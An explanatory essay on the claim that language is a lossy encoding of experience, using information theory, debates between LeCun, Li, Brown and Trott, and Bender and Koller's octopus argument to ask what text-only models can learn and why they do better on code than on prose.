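# Language as a lossy encoding of experience: what models can learn from text, and why they do better on code than on prose

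## The argument and the ideas it rests on

If language is a lossy encoding of experience, words keep only part of what a speaker perceives and means, and nobody can rebuild the whole from them. The term "lossy" comes from data compression. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives the example of a photograph on a phone. The raw image, with colour values for every pixel, would take up about 25 megabytes, while the JPEG file takes up about 3. Most people can't see the difference, but no software can restore the missing detail exactly.

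Researchers in artificial intelligence apply the idea to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because those programs learn mostly from written text. If text leaves out much of the world, a program that learns from text should miss it too. People who reason this way often add an observation about computer code, which is also text but seems to suit the models much better than ordinary prose does. The full argument has five steps:

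1. Words carry only part of what people experience and mean.
2. A learner that sees only words cannot recover the rest.
3. A program's text and the rules of its programming language together fix what the program does.
4. So learning from text should go further for code than for prose.
5. Models do in fact do better on code.

Each step can be false even if the others are true. Any one account of an event may leave out a great deal, but a learner might still recover much of it from millions of accounts that leave out different things. A program's text may determine its result, but a model may still be unable to work that result out. Models may also do better on code for a reason unrelated to what words leave out. The main rival explanation is that a computer can easily check code by running it, so developers can give models far more practice at it. This weakens the support step 5 lends to the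 first four, because the rival explanation fits the observation about as well as the argument does.

### How a language model learns

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation between the computer scientist Yann LeCun and Google's James Manyika, explains that this works so well for text because the vocabulary is finite, so a model can spread its probability over the whole list. LeCun adds that nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video.

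In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Language models and the ineffable*, by the cognitive scientist Sean Trott, uses the example "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke." After "it", a model that has processed enough text will put much of its probability on words like "broke" and "shattered", even though it has never been shown a vase.

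In one later stage, experts write good answers and developers train the model to imitate them. LeCun complains that this gets very expensive as the range of questions grows, and that there are always many rare questions the experts never covered. In another stage, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces many outputs, people rate them, and training raises the probability of the ones they liked. When the outputs are programs or mathematical proofs, a computer can run or check them and supply the rating.

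A strictly text-only model has been pretrained on written text and has had no training on images, actions or human feedback. The leading models of late 2026 also learn from images and from the results of running programs, so the text-only model is a limiting case. The argument applies cleanly to it, but almost all the striking evidence comes from products that have had the other kinds of training as well. Such a product's success on code may therefore not be due to the text it read, and its failure on a physical task may not be due to a shortage of images.

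### Counting what a word leaves open

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, provides the unit for step 1, the bit. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about something. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely options have an entropy of 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one. In general, entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each.

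Suppose a speaker has one of four things in mind and names it with a single word:

| What the speaker means | Probability | Word |
|---|---|---|
| a flying animal | 1/4 | bat |
| a club for hitting a ball | 1/4 | bat |
| a bird that hunts at night | 1/4 | owl |
| a covering for the hand | 1/4 | glove |

Before the speaker says a word, the listener has 2 bits of uncertainty about what she means. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one thing once you know another. If the speaker says "owl" or "glove", no uncertainty remains. If she says "bat", which she does half the time, two equally likely meanings remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The conditional entropy of the meaning given the word is the average over the three words, ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 0 = 0.5 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, here 2 − 0.5 =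 1.5 bits.

Context, meaning everything other than the utterance that helps the listener interpret it, can remove the leftover half bit. At a baseball ground "bat" causes no confusion. Suppose, though, that the speaker who means the animal has just watched one particular bat, which could have had any of eight equally likely combinations of size and colour, and she still says only "bat". That adds 3 bits to a case that comes up a quarter of the time, so the entropy of what she has in mind rises to 2.75 bits. The word still removes 1.5 bits, leaving 1.25. If the listener also knows whether she is in a cave or at a baseball ground, 0.75 bits remain. These are the bat's size and colour, which she didn't mention and which her location doesn't reveal. A longer description could include them, so the loss depends on how much people say as well as on what language can express.

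All these figures assume a listener who already has the table. A text-only model has only the right-hand column (bat, owl, bat, glove, and so on for trillions of words). So steps 1 and 2 are different claims, although people often confuse them. Step 1 is about how much a word leaves unspecified for someone who knows the language and the world, while step 2 is about whether a learner could ever reconstruct the left-hand column from the right-hand one.

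Pretraining also has a score in bits, the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives "broke" a probability of one half scores 1 bit on that token, and a model that gives it one sixteenth scores 4. The lowest average any model can reach is the conditional entropy of the next token given the text before it, which involves only words. The uncertainty about a speaker's meaning given her words is a separate conditional entropy, and the two are easy to confuse. A model could reach the minimum for next-token prediction without anyone knowing how well it inferred what speakers meant.

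Still, real text is much richer than a column of nouns. "Bat" appears near "cave" and "wings" in some passages and near "pitcher" in others, so a model can learn that the word has two uses without having seen either object. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes language as a compressor with a shared codebook, in which each word is an index into a table that speaker and listener both hold. On this account, text contains the indices and the relations among them, so a model can recover the structure of the codebook. The content of each entry comes from the senses, and a model without senses has to infer it from neighbouring entries. This is a weaker claim than step 2 as stated above, because such inferences may be quite good, and experiments are needed to measure how good.

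Code differs because the leftover uncertainty can be zero. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the software security firm Trail of Bits, uses the example of the Python line `result = x + y`. The language guarantees that an addition happens, whatever the interpreter (the program that runs the code) does to speed it up. Given the whole program, its inputs and the rules of the language, the conditional entropy of the result is 0 bits, at least if the program doesn't draw random numbers or depend on anything outside itself. The firm notes an exception for cryptographic code, which has to take the same amount of time on every input because an attacker could otherwise learn something from the delays. A high-level language may not preserve that timing, even though its rules fix the program's result.

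An answer with zero uncertainty can also be hard to find. A ten-line program that searches for the factors of a very large number completely determines its output, but a reader could spend years on it without learning what the output is. Entropy measures what remains undetermined, not the work needed to find what is already determined. Step 4 therefore needs the premise, which its proponents rarely state, that a model can learn to work out what a text determines.

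### Who makes the argument, and who rejects it

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, comes closest to making the whole argument in public. He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and then co-founded AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems that predict how the state of the world will change after an action. In January 2026 the company's website opened with the statement that real intelligence "does not start in language", Quartz reported.

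LeCun makes the argument most fully in an interview with Annelies Gamble, whose firm is an investor in his company, in *AI for the Real World*. He told her that much of human knowledge has nothing to do with language, and that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. To support this, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as a large model processes in pretraining. He made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he said language models work well because manipulating symbols is "the substrate of reasoning". For everyday common sense and planning, he said, "they're just never going to get there." According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he made the same argument at the RAISE Summit, a technology conference, where he granted that the models can write code and pass the bar exam but called them essentially useless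 on video and industrial sensor data.

His reason for exempting code is looser than step 3. He says that in code and mathematics the symbols are themselves the thing to reason about, and he doesn't appeal to the rules that fix what a program does. That reason would cover an informal proof on a blackboard as well as a Python script. He also relies on a separate claim, the one about video frames, that next-token prediction suits a finite vocabulary and breaks down on continuous, noisy signals. This is an objection to a training method, so it could be true even if text left nothing out. It would explain why training a model on video in the same way might not supply what text leaves out. Someone could accept this claim and reject step 2, or the reverse.

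Fei-Fei Li accepts the first two steps and mentions code only in passing. She created ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that helped start the current era of AI, and co-founded World Labs, which makes software that generates three-dimensional scenes. Like LeCun, she has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In *From Words to Worlds* (November 2025), she called language models "wordsmiths in the dark" while granting that they produce "mountains of code", but she didn't explain why code should be easier for them. *After LLMs*, Latent Space's web page for a podcast with her, calls language "a lossy, low-bandwidth channel" for describing a three-dimensional world, which is nearly the wording of step 1.

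Li's evidence is that the best models of the time rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. But those were multimodal models, trained on pictures as well as text, so they didn't fail in 2025 because they had seen only words. Li partly blames the way such models turn images and video into one- or two-dimensional sequences, which is closer to LeCun's objection about method than to the claim that language is lossy.

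Roboticists make a more physical version of the case. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2026) that picking up a coffee mug involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup, and that all this is far more complex than predicting the next word. He is surely right about the difficulty, but it is weak evidence about what a model understands. A text-based model has no hands, and Trott, who uses the same example, compares testing it on whether it can pick up a cup of coffee to asking people how high they can levitate.

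The comparison between code and prose goes back at least to New Savanna's *Why do LLMs appear much better at generating code than generating general text?* (2023), a blog post from the first months of ChatGPT. It quoted a developer with fifty years' experience who said the models only seemed good at code because people gave them the simplest cases and forgave their mistakes. That reply now looks wrong, and even LeCun names coding as one of the two things language models do well. But the worry about easy tests was fair at the time. The speaker in *How Language Models Model Programming Languages and How Programmers Model Language Models*, a talk at the trading firm Jane Street, says early evaluations of code-writing models were almost all in Python, even for models trained on many programming languages. So for some years, claims that models were better on code rested mostly on exercises in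 Python.

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, rejects the argument outright. He debated LeCun in late 2025 at Pioneer Works' *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*. As The Decoder reported, Brown compared next-token prediction to biological evolution, in which a simple rule applied at enormous scale produced complicated abilities that nobody designed. He pointed out that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers examining the models' internals find pathways for arithmetic and other mathematics that no one programmed. He saw no sign that progress with more data and computing power was levelling off.

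Brown gives good evidence that prediction can yield more than imitation, but this does little to weaken LeCun's argument, because mathematics is one of the two domains where LeCun expects language models to succeed. A critic of step 2 needs examples of models succeeding where the argument predicts failure, such as in reasoning about the behaviour of rocks and vases. Trott has some. He had expected reasoning about the physical and social world to require experience of it, and was surprised to find that models trained only to predict the next word show some sensitivity to whether an event is physically plausible and to what a character in a story believes. They are less sensitive to these things than people are, and he doesn't claim that they reach their answers the way people do.

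Trott also raises a difficulty in principle for defenders of step 2. To test a text-only model, a researcher has to write the task in words and read the answer in words. Some set of representations learned from words could in principle solve any task that takes this form, even if the solution were only a giant lookup table. Trott adds that this doesn't show ordinary pretraining will find such a solution. Defenders of step 2 then have two options. They can name a task in words that models keep failing however much text they process, but then their claim that models cannot do it becomes a prediction that the next model may refute. Or they can point to experiences that no one can put into words, but no test of a text-only model could show whether they are right.

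## What words leave out of experience

Step 1 of the argument is that words carry only part of what people experience and mean. This is easy to accept, but it leaves open how much is lost and whether the loss matters. Information theory describes any lossy encoding with two numbers. The rate is the number of bits the message uses, and the distortion is the average error in what the receiver reconstructs from it. Saving a photo as a smaller JPEG file, for example, lowers the rate and increases the distortion.

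### Rate and distortion

Colour words are a simple example. Suppose a speaker wants to tell a listener about one hue on a 360-degree circle, with every hue equally likely. If her language has k colour words, each covering an equal slice of the circle, a word carries log₂(k) bits. Each slice is 360/k degrees wide and the listener's best guess is its middle, so his error ranges from 0 to 180/k degrees and averages 90/k degrees.

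| Colour words | Bits per word | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90° |
| 2 | 1 | 45° |
| 4 | 2 | 22.5° |
| 8 | 3 | 11.25° |
| 16 | 4 | about 5.6° |

Each extra bit used to describe a hue halves the error, but no finite vocabulary can eliminate it, because hue varies continuously. Camera sensors and nerves lose information too, so the loss is not peculiar to language. Step 1 adds little to the argument until someone shows that the loss is large and affects things that matter.

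What counts as an error depends on the purpose. A cook who only wants to know whether a tomato is ripe needs just two color words, provided the boundary between them separates ripe from unripe. With that one bit of information she makes no mistakes about ripeness, although her estimate of the exact hue would be far off.

The table also assumes that the speaker and listener cut the circle in the same places, but people's meanings don't match that closely. Louis Martí and colleagues (2023), whose study Xie and Alanwar summarise, looked for clusters in what 100 people meant by common nouns such as "penguin". They found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings per noun and estimated that 10 to 30 exist in the population. People assumed that others shared their own version.

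Suppose the speaker's slices of the hue circle are all shifted 20 degrees from the listener's. For slices of width w, the mean error is then w/4 + 20²/w degrees. The error is 26.9 degrees with four words and 20.1 with eight, so doubling the vocabulary removes a quarter of the error instead of the half it would remove if the slices lined up. More words help only as far as people agree on what they mean. Someone reading a finished text cannot notice a mismatch and ask about it, as people can in conversation.

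### Where the detail goes

Some detail is lost because the vocabulary is too coarse for it. English speakers, for example, mostly describe smells by naming the source ("like lemon"). But Xie and Alanwar cite research on Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers in Malaysia, which has about a dozen abstract words for odours. Its speakers name smells as consistently as they name colours. In a comparison of 20 languages, smell was the hardest sense to put into words in most, but not all. So vocabularies differ in how coarse they are, and a community that cares about smells can develop more precise words for them.

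Faces seem hard to describe in any language, and a 1990 experiment suggested that trying to describe one makes it harder to recognize. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber's face. Those people were then 22 to 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a line-up. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

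Dozens of laboratories later repeated the experiment to an agreed plan. According to Xie and Alanwar, 31 laboratories found a drop of only 4 points when people wrote the description straight after the video. When people waited 20 minutes before writing it, as in one of the original experiments, 22 laboratories found a drop of 16 points. The effect is real but depends heavily on timing. It is also indirect evidence about what words leave out, because describing a face might make witnesses more reluctant to pick anyone.

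Writers also leave out details they don't think to mention, like the size and colour of the bat in the earlier example. These gaps are not random, because people leave out what they think the listener already knows. A writer is more likely to mention a sheep's colour if the sheep is black. A learner who only counted phrases could therefore conclude that most sheep are black, and would have to correct this from encyclopedias and picture books that do mention white sheep.

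The rest of the detail stays in the situation. "Put it over there" is clear between two people moving a sofa but means almost nothing on a page. A transcript also drops the emotion and speaker identity that, as Xie and Alanwar note, the voice conveys separately from the syllables.

Each of these losses affects a text-only model differently. A coarse vocabulary limits everyone who relies on words, however much they read. More text can help with what one writer leaves unsaid, because another may state it. When a speaker leaves out details that are evident from the situation, a listener who is present loses nothing, but a later reader loses all of those details.

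### Vocabularies that waste few bits

A vocabulary can lose detail efficiently or inefficiently. A language with seven words for shades of red and one for all other colours could convey up to 3 bits per colour word, like any other set of eight words, but it would serve most speakers badly. *Quantifiers in Natural Language* describes the two extremes of the trade-off between simplicity and informativeness. A language with a single word is very easy to learn but can't distinguish between things, while one with a separate expression for every possible meaning would be perfectly informative but too complex to learn.

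Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues (2018) tested how close colour vocabularies come to the best possible trade-off between complexity and accuracy. They measured complexity as the mutual information between the colour a speaker has in mind and the word chosen for it, and accuracy as how well the word lets a listener reconstruct the colour. Each level of complexity has a maximum possible accuracy, and Xie and Alanwar report that the colour vocabularies of more than a hundred languages lie near it. *An Efficient Communication Analysis of Modal Typology* lists similar findings for kinship terms, number words and the names of containers, among others.

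The result is good evidence that languages discard detail efficiently. The loss can still be large, because even a language with very few colour words can be near-optimal for a vocabulary that small. What counts as optimal also depends on the researchers' assumptions about how people perceive colours and how often they need to talk about each one.

### Bits per second

The argument's defenders usually describe the loss as a difference in speed, since the senses take in far more information per second than speech conveys. Both rates need careful interpretation.

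The best-known measurement for speech comes from Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*. They recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading versions of the same 15 texts and counted syllables per second. They used separate written material to calculate the average uncertainty about a syllable, given the one before it in the same word. This ranged from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains that 5 bits amounts to guessing among 32 possible syllables, and 8 bits to guessing among 256.

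Speakers of languages with less information per syllable talked faster, so speech carried about 39 bits per second across languages, with a standard deviation of about 5. These bits measure how hard syllables are to predict, so fluent nonsense made of ordinary words would score about as high as a lecture. The researchers checked their figure against the number of syllables each language needed for the same content, and the two agreed closely (a correlation of 0.91). That supports the comparison between languages, but it doesn't show that speech conveys 39 bits of meaning per second.

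Listeners also use much more than the previous syllable to predict what comes next. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about 1 bit per character for someone who can use the preceding text. At a comfortable lecture speed of 160 words a minute, that is about 13 bits per second.

Language models can use longer stretches of text than Shannon's human guessers could. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how many bits four open models needed to encode the next character of web pages, encyclopedia articles and poems. On web pages the number was still falling after 10,000 characters of context. They suggest that once a reader knows what sort of text it is, the remaining uncertainty may be under half a bit per character, which would put the lecture below 7 bits per second. LeCun instead counted raw bytes, which gives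 up to 12 bytes, or 96 bits, per second for language.

The same stream of speech can carry 96, 39, 13 or fewer than 7 bits per second, and the rate falls as the listener knows more and can predict more. A low bit rate can therefore be a sign that the speaker and listener share a lot of knowledge.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements from nearly a century of research and estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. Their basic example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is 10 keystrokes a second at about 1 bit per character. Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce about a thousand different strings of letters in the next second, and picking one out of a thousand takes 10 bits.

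To check whether slow fingers were the cause, they looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A record-holder inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being", Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cone, one of the colour-sensitive cells in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the eye's six million cones can together transmit about 1.6 billion. That is roughly 100 million times the rate at which people act on information, a ratio the paper calls perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

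| Stage | Bits per second | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 billion | the most the cells can transmit | Zheng and Meister |
| Optic nerve, upper limit | 100 million | a million fibres under strong stimulation | Zheng and Meister |
| Optic nerve, from recordings | about 10 million | guinea-pig measurements scaled to a human eye | Xie and Alanwar |
| Speech | 39 | syllables, given the previous one | Coupé and colleagues |
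| Typing | 10 | characters, given the preceding text | Zheng and Meister |

The figure of 10 depends on a rule about what to count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. Anything the task ignores counts as zero, however much the nervous system does to produce it.

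The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski dispute this limit in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). According to Xie and Alanwar, the two accept it for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they believe uses most of the central nervous system's neurons and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He called the case for the limit on conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

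Both positions apply fairly well to the question about language. People can talk about what reaches the slow, conscious stage of processing, but much of what keeps them upright never gets there. If text is missing something large, it is more likely to involve balance and grip than facts about penguins. This supports the roboticists' worry about coffee mugs more than LeCun's wider claim about common sense.

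### A child's eyes and a training corpus

LeCun has compared a child's visual input with a model's training text at least twice, with different results. Le (2025) describes the earlier comparison in *Model Distillation*. A large model trains on 10¹³ tokens, which LeCun counted as roughly 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has two optic nerves of a million fibres each. At 10 bytes per fibre per second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, which LeCun put at 50 times the model's total. In his later count, as in the estimate he gave Gamble, the two are roughly equal. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives about 10¹⁴ bytes for both the child's visual input and all the text on the internet.

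For the same hours and the same nerves, LeCun's later figure implies about 1 byte per fibre per second instead of 10. The guinea-pig recordings suggest a similar rate, since 10 million bits per second spread over a million fibres is 10 bits, or 1.25 bytes, each. The earlier figure is nearer the upper limit for strongly stimulated fibres. The later figure is better supported, and it removes the child's fifty-fold lead. LeCun can still argue that a four-year-old takes in as much data in 16,000 hours as a person could read in about 400,000 years.

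Measured in words, a language model gets far more data than a child. Frank (2023) estimates that a five-year-old has heard up to about 60 million words, and a child who hears little language perhaps 6 million. The 10¹³ tokens in LeCun's first count are about 7.5 trillion words, more than 100,000 times the larger figure. Children's learning clearly depends on something besides how much language they hear. It could be what they see, as LeCun thinks, but it could also be what they do with their hands, how other people respond to them, or what evolution built in. The byte count doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

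### From few bits to little knowledge

Text does not necessarily contain little knowledge just because it has few bits. An hour of video of a blank wall can take up gigabytes, but nobody would learn much from it. Most of what reaches the eye can be predicted from what reached it a moment earlier or from what reaches nearby points. The retina removes some of this repetition before the signal leaves the eye, which is why the optic nerve's capacity is at least ten times smaller than that of the cones.

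Zheng and Meister take this point much further, using a famous experiment on kittens. Researchers raised the animals in surroundings painted with vertical stripes, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. Edges in ordinary surroundings run in all directions, a range of 180 degrees. The edges these kittens saw covered about 40 degrees, allowing for tilts of the head. Even if a kitten's brain had learned the narrower range perfectly, it would have gained log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, from all that visual experience.

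The calculation is right for the direction of edges, but it is a poor guide to how much an animal could learn by looking at the world, since describing how objects move, break and hide one another would take far more than 2 bits. Zheng and Meister reply that no one has shown how more than a small amount of information could get in without passing through the slow stage. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection weakens that reply for movement skills.

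At 10 bits per second, the child in LeCun's calculation would take in 72 megabytes over those 16,000 hours, about a millionth of what her optic nerves carried on the later count. Zheng and Meister's limit for a hundred-year life without sleep is under 4 gigabytes. At 1 bit per character, 10¹³ tokens of English hold as much information as about 1,500 such lifetimes. The true number is smaller, because documents repeat one another and Shannon's figure doesn't allow for that. But anyone who accepts the 10-bit limit can't also argue that the amount of information in text is too small.

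The difference between a child and a model would then lie in which bits each receives. A child chooses where to look and can drop a cup and see at once what happens, while a model reads what other people chose to write down for their own purposes.

LeCun grants that video is more repetitive than text, but argues that a system learning by prediction needs repetition, because it can use each part of the signal to check its guesses about the others. That is a fair point about training. But it means that the byte count measures how much practice material video provides, and no longer shows that the knowledge gained from it can't be learned in other ways. Text is repetitive too, or models couldn't learn from it by predicting the next token.

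Compression can also keep most of what matters if the receiver has enough prior knowledge. Xie and Alanwar describe systems that reduce a picture to a caption and a very coarse numerical sketch, then use an image generator to redraw it. The results look realistic at about 0.003 bits per pixel, which is less than 100 bytes for a picture 512 pixels square, or about as much as a short sentence of text. The generator fills in features such as fur, shadows and wood grain based on the pictures it trained on, so the result resembles the original but differs in detail.

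The defenders of step 2 have a better argument than the one about bandwidth. A hundred bytes are enough only for a receiver that has already processed many pictures. Most writers assume their readers can see and touch, and leave out what such readers can fill in. A text-only model gets these short messages without the experience they rely on. People blind from birth have a similar limitation and still learn a lot, at least about what animals look like.

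### Why ambiguity can be efficient

Steven Piantadosi, Harry Tily and Edward Gibson argued in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* (2012) that leaving detail to the situation, as the ambiguous word "bat" does, makes a language more efficient. Their first argument is that context usually gives a listener some information about the meaning, so a language that spelled out everything would use bits to repeat what the listener already has. Any efficient language will therefore look ambiguous when examined without its context.

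In the earlier example of four equally likely meanings, using "bat" for both the animal and the club cuts the average from 2 bits to 1.5, and a listener who knows the place can still tell which is meant. If people mentioned owls only where they mention the animal, and gloves only where they mention the club, a second word could cover both owls and gloves. Two words would then cover all four meanings at 1 bit each, which is the minimum because a listener who knows the place still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the meaning.

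Their second argument is that ambiguity saves effort by letting speakers reuse words that are short, common and easy to pronounce. If so, the words that take the least effort should have the most meanings. In English, German and Dutch, they found that words which are shorter, more frequent or made of more typical sounds do tend to have more meanings. *The morphospace of language networks* describes an older model of this trade-off between effort and ambiguity. At one extreme each thing has its own word, and at the other a single word stands for everything. The model's proponents speculated that human languages sit at the boundary between the two.

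Ambiguity is efficient only for listeners who have the context, and some kinds of writing preserve more of that context than others. An encyclopedia writer can't rely on the reader's surroundings and has to put most of the context into words. Two mechanics under a car can manage with "hold that" and "no, the other one", but a transcript of their conversation would be nearly useless. A text-only model learns from both kinds of text. In text like the mechanics' transcript, the missing context limits how well anyone could recover what the speakers meant, however large the corpus.

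## Why an utterance does not fix what its speaker meant

Readers of the mechanics' transcript know what "hold" and "that" mean, but can't tell what one mechanic wanted the other to hold. Linguists distinguish between form, standing meaning and intended meaning. Form is the observable sounds or characters, apart from what they are about. Standing meaning is what an expression means by the conventions of its language, whoever uses it. Intended meaning is what a speaker wants to convey with it on a particular occasion. "Hold that" has one form and one standing meaning, but its intended meaning can change from one use to the next.

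In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) describe how people get from linguistic form to a speaker's intention. The speaker chooses an expression whose standing meaning suits her purpose in the situation. The listener recovers the standing meaning, then uses what he knows about her and the situation to work out that purpose. Most of the interpretation can happen in this last step. For example, when a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", that person has to realise that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat.

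Plain sentences have the same gap. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) imagine a woman called Sita who sees a baseball bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they think she means the club. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge her statement false, which makes sense only if her intention determines what "bat" meant. They rely on intuition rather than a survey, but the intuition seems right. In this case, neither the words nor the scene would lead a listener to what she meant.

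### The octopus argument

The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller used this gap to argue that no amount of text can teach a model meaning. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands and chatting by telegraph over an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

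The octopus handles small talk well, because a reply only has to fit what came before. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for B's suggestions. The octopus can't build it, because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do when A sent similarly worded messages, and A may well be satisfied. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs B for a way to turn them into a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller put a similar plea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

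Underneath the story is a short argument:

1. Meaning links forms to something outside language, such as objects, actions or a speaker's purposes.
2. A text-only model receives forms and nothing else.
3. Forms alone do not contain enough information to reconstruct the links.
4. So a text-only model cannot learn meaning, whether standing or intended.

Bender and Koller apply the same reasoning to a model that has seen only Java programs. They offer the first premise as a working definition, and the second is true of any strictly text-only model, so the argument depends on the claim that forms hold too little information. Besides the octopus, they support this claim with an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each entry explains a word the learner can't read with more words the learner can't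 read.

The octopus has less to learn from than a language model does. It sees only messages between two people who share a way of life and never need to explain what a coconut is, whereas a large corpus also contains botany textbooks, recipes and instructions for building catapults. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text does not matter, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. This is a good objection to a learner that only memorises, but a weaker one to a learner that finds general patterns, and it is disputed whether prediction produces such a learner.

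The story's prediction about what chatbots would be unable to do has not held up. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models now often give plausible replies to questions about coconut catapults, so they retell the story in a way that the castaways may never notice the switch. In that version the octopus still means nothing by "coconut", but no conversation could expose it, and the argument no longer implies that a text-only model will fail at anything people ask it in words.

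Bender and Koller had already partly taken this approach. They discussed systems that learn to translate between two languages from unpaired texts in each. They wrote that if such a system ever matched ordinary translation software, the surprising consequence would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A defender can always protect the conclusion this way, but doing so makes "meaning" matter less to what a model can do.

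### A ceiling for any listener

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, ask a narrower question that has a mathematical answer. How often could the best possible listener recover a speaker's intended meaning from one utterance alone? They write M for the intended meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context, and split the uncertainty that the utterance leaves into two parts:

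H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

H(M|U) is the conditional entropy of the meaning given the utterance. H(M|U,C) is the uncertainty that remains when the context is also known, and I(M;C|U) is the uncertainty that the context removes. In the earlier example of one particular bat, the word left 1.25 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the speaker's location removed 0.5 bits of that.

Cheng and Cotterell assume that H(M|U,C) is usually small, since people in the same situation mostly understand each other. Sita's bat is an exception, and so are the people in Martí's study who attached different meanings to "penguin" without knowing it. The assumption is reasonable for most conversations, and when it holds, context resolves nearly all the ambiguity the words leave.

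Suppose a woman answers one of four equally likely questions, and is equally likely to say "yes" or "no" to each:

| Question | "Yes" means | "No" means |
|---|---|---|
| Do you want tea? | she wants tea | she doesn't want tea |
| Is it raining? | it is raining | it is dry |
| Has the bus gone? | the bus has gone | the bus is still to come |
| Is the door locked? | the door is locked | the door is open |

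Two possible answers to four possible questions give eight equally likely meanings. A listener who has heard neither the question nor the answer has 3 bits of uncertainty about what the speaker will convey. The answer supplies 1 bit and leaves 2. The question supplies those 2 bits, so someone who heard both is certain. In the formula, this is 2 = 0 + 2, where 2 bits remain after the answer alone, 0 remain after both, and the question supplies the other 2. An eavesdropper who hears only "yes" has four equally likely meanings to choose from, so his best guess is right 25% of the time.

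For the general case Cheng and Cotterell use Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Imagine that someone who knows the true meaning has to correct the listener's guess. She must first tell him whether it was right. On average this takes at most H₂(e) bits, where e is the probability of a wrong guess and H₂(e) is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome. If he was wrong, she must tell him which of the other N − 1 meanings was correct, and this takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. Her corrections remove all his uncertainty, so they must add up to at least as many bits as he was missing:

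H(M|U) ≤ H₂(e) + e × log₂(N − 1)

With 2 bits missing and eight possible meanings, the error rate e is at least about 0.37, so no listener can be right more than about 63% of the time.

That is far above the 25% that the eavesdropper can achieve, because the formula uses only the number of meanings and the number of missing bits. A listener could also be missing 2 bits because one meaning has a probability of 63% and the other seven have about 5% each. He would then be right 63% of the time by always choosing the likely one. When the missing 2 bits come from four equally likely meanings, none is a better guess than the others. The theorem gives an upper limit on accuracy, which may be well above what a listener can achieve.

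The ceiling holds however the listener arrives at a guess. A language model turns the utterance into internal numbers, which can't carry more information about the speaker's meaning than the utterance did. More training doesn't change this. The theorem already assumes that the listener knows the whole table, including which meanings go with which words and how often. A fluent English speaker who overheard only "yes" would face the same ceiling as a model.

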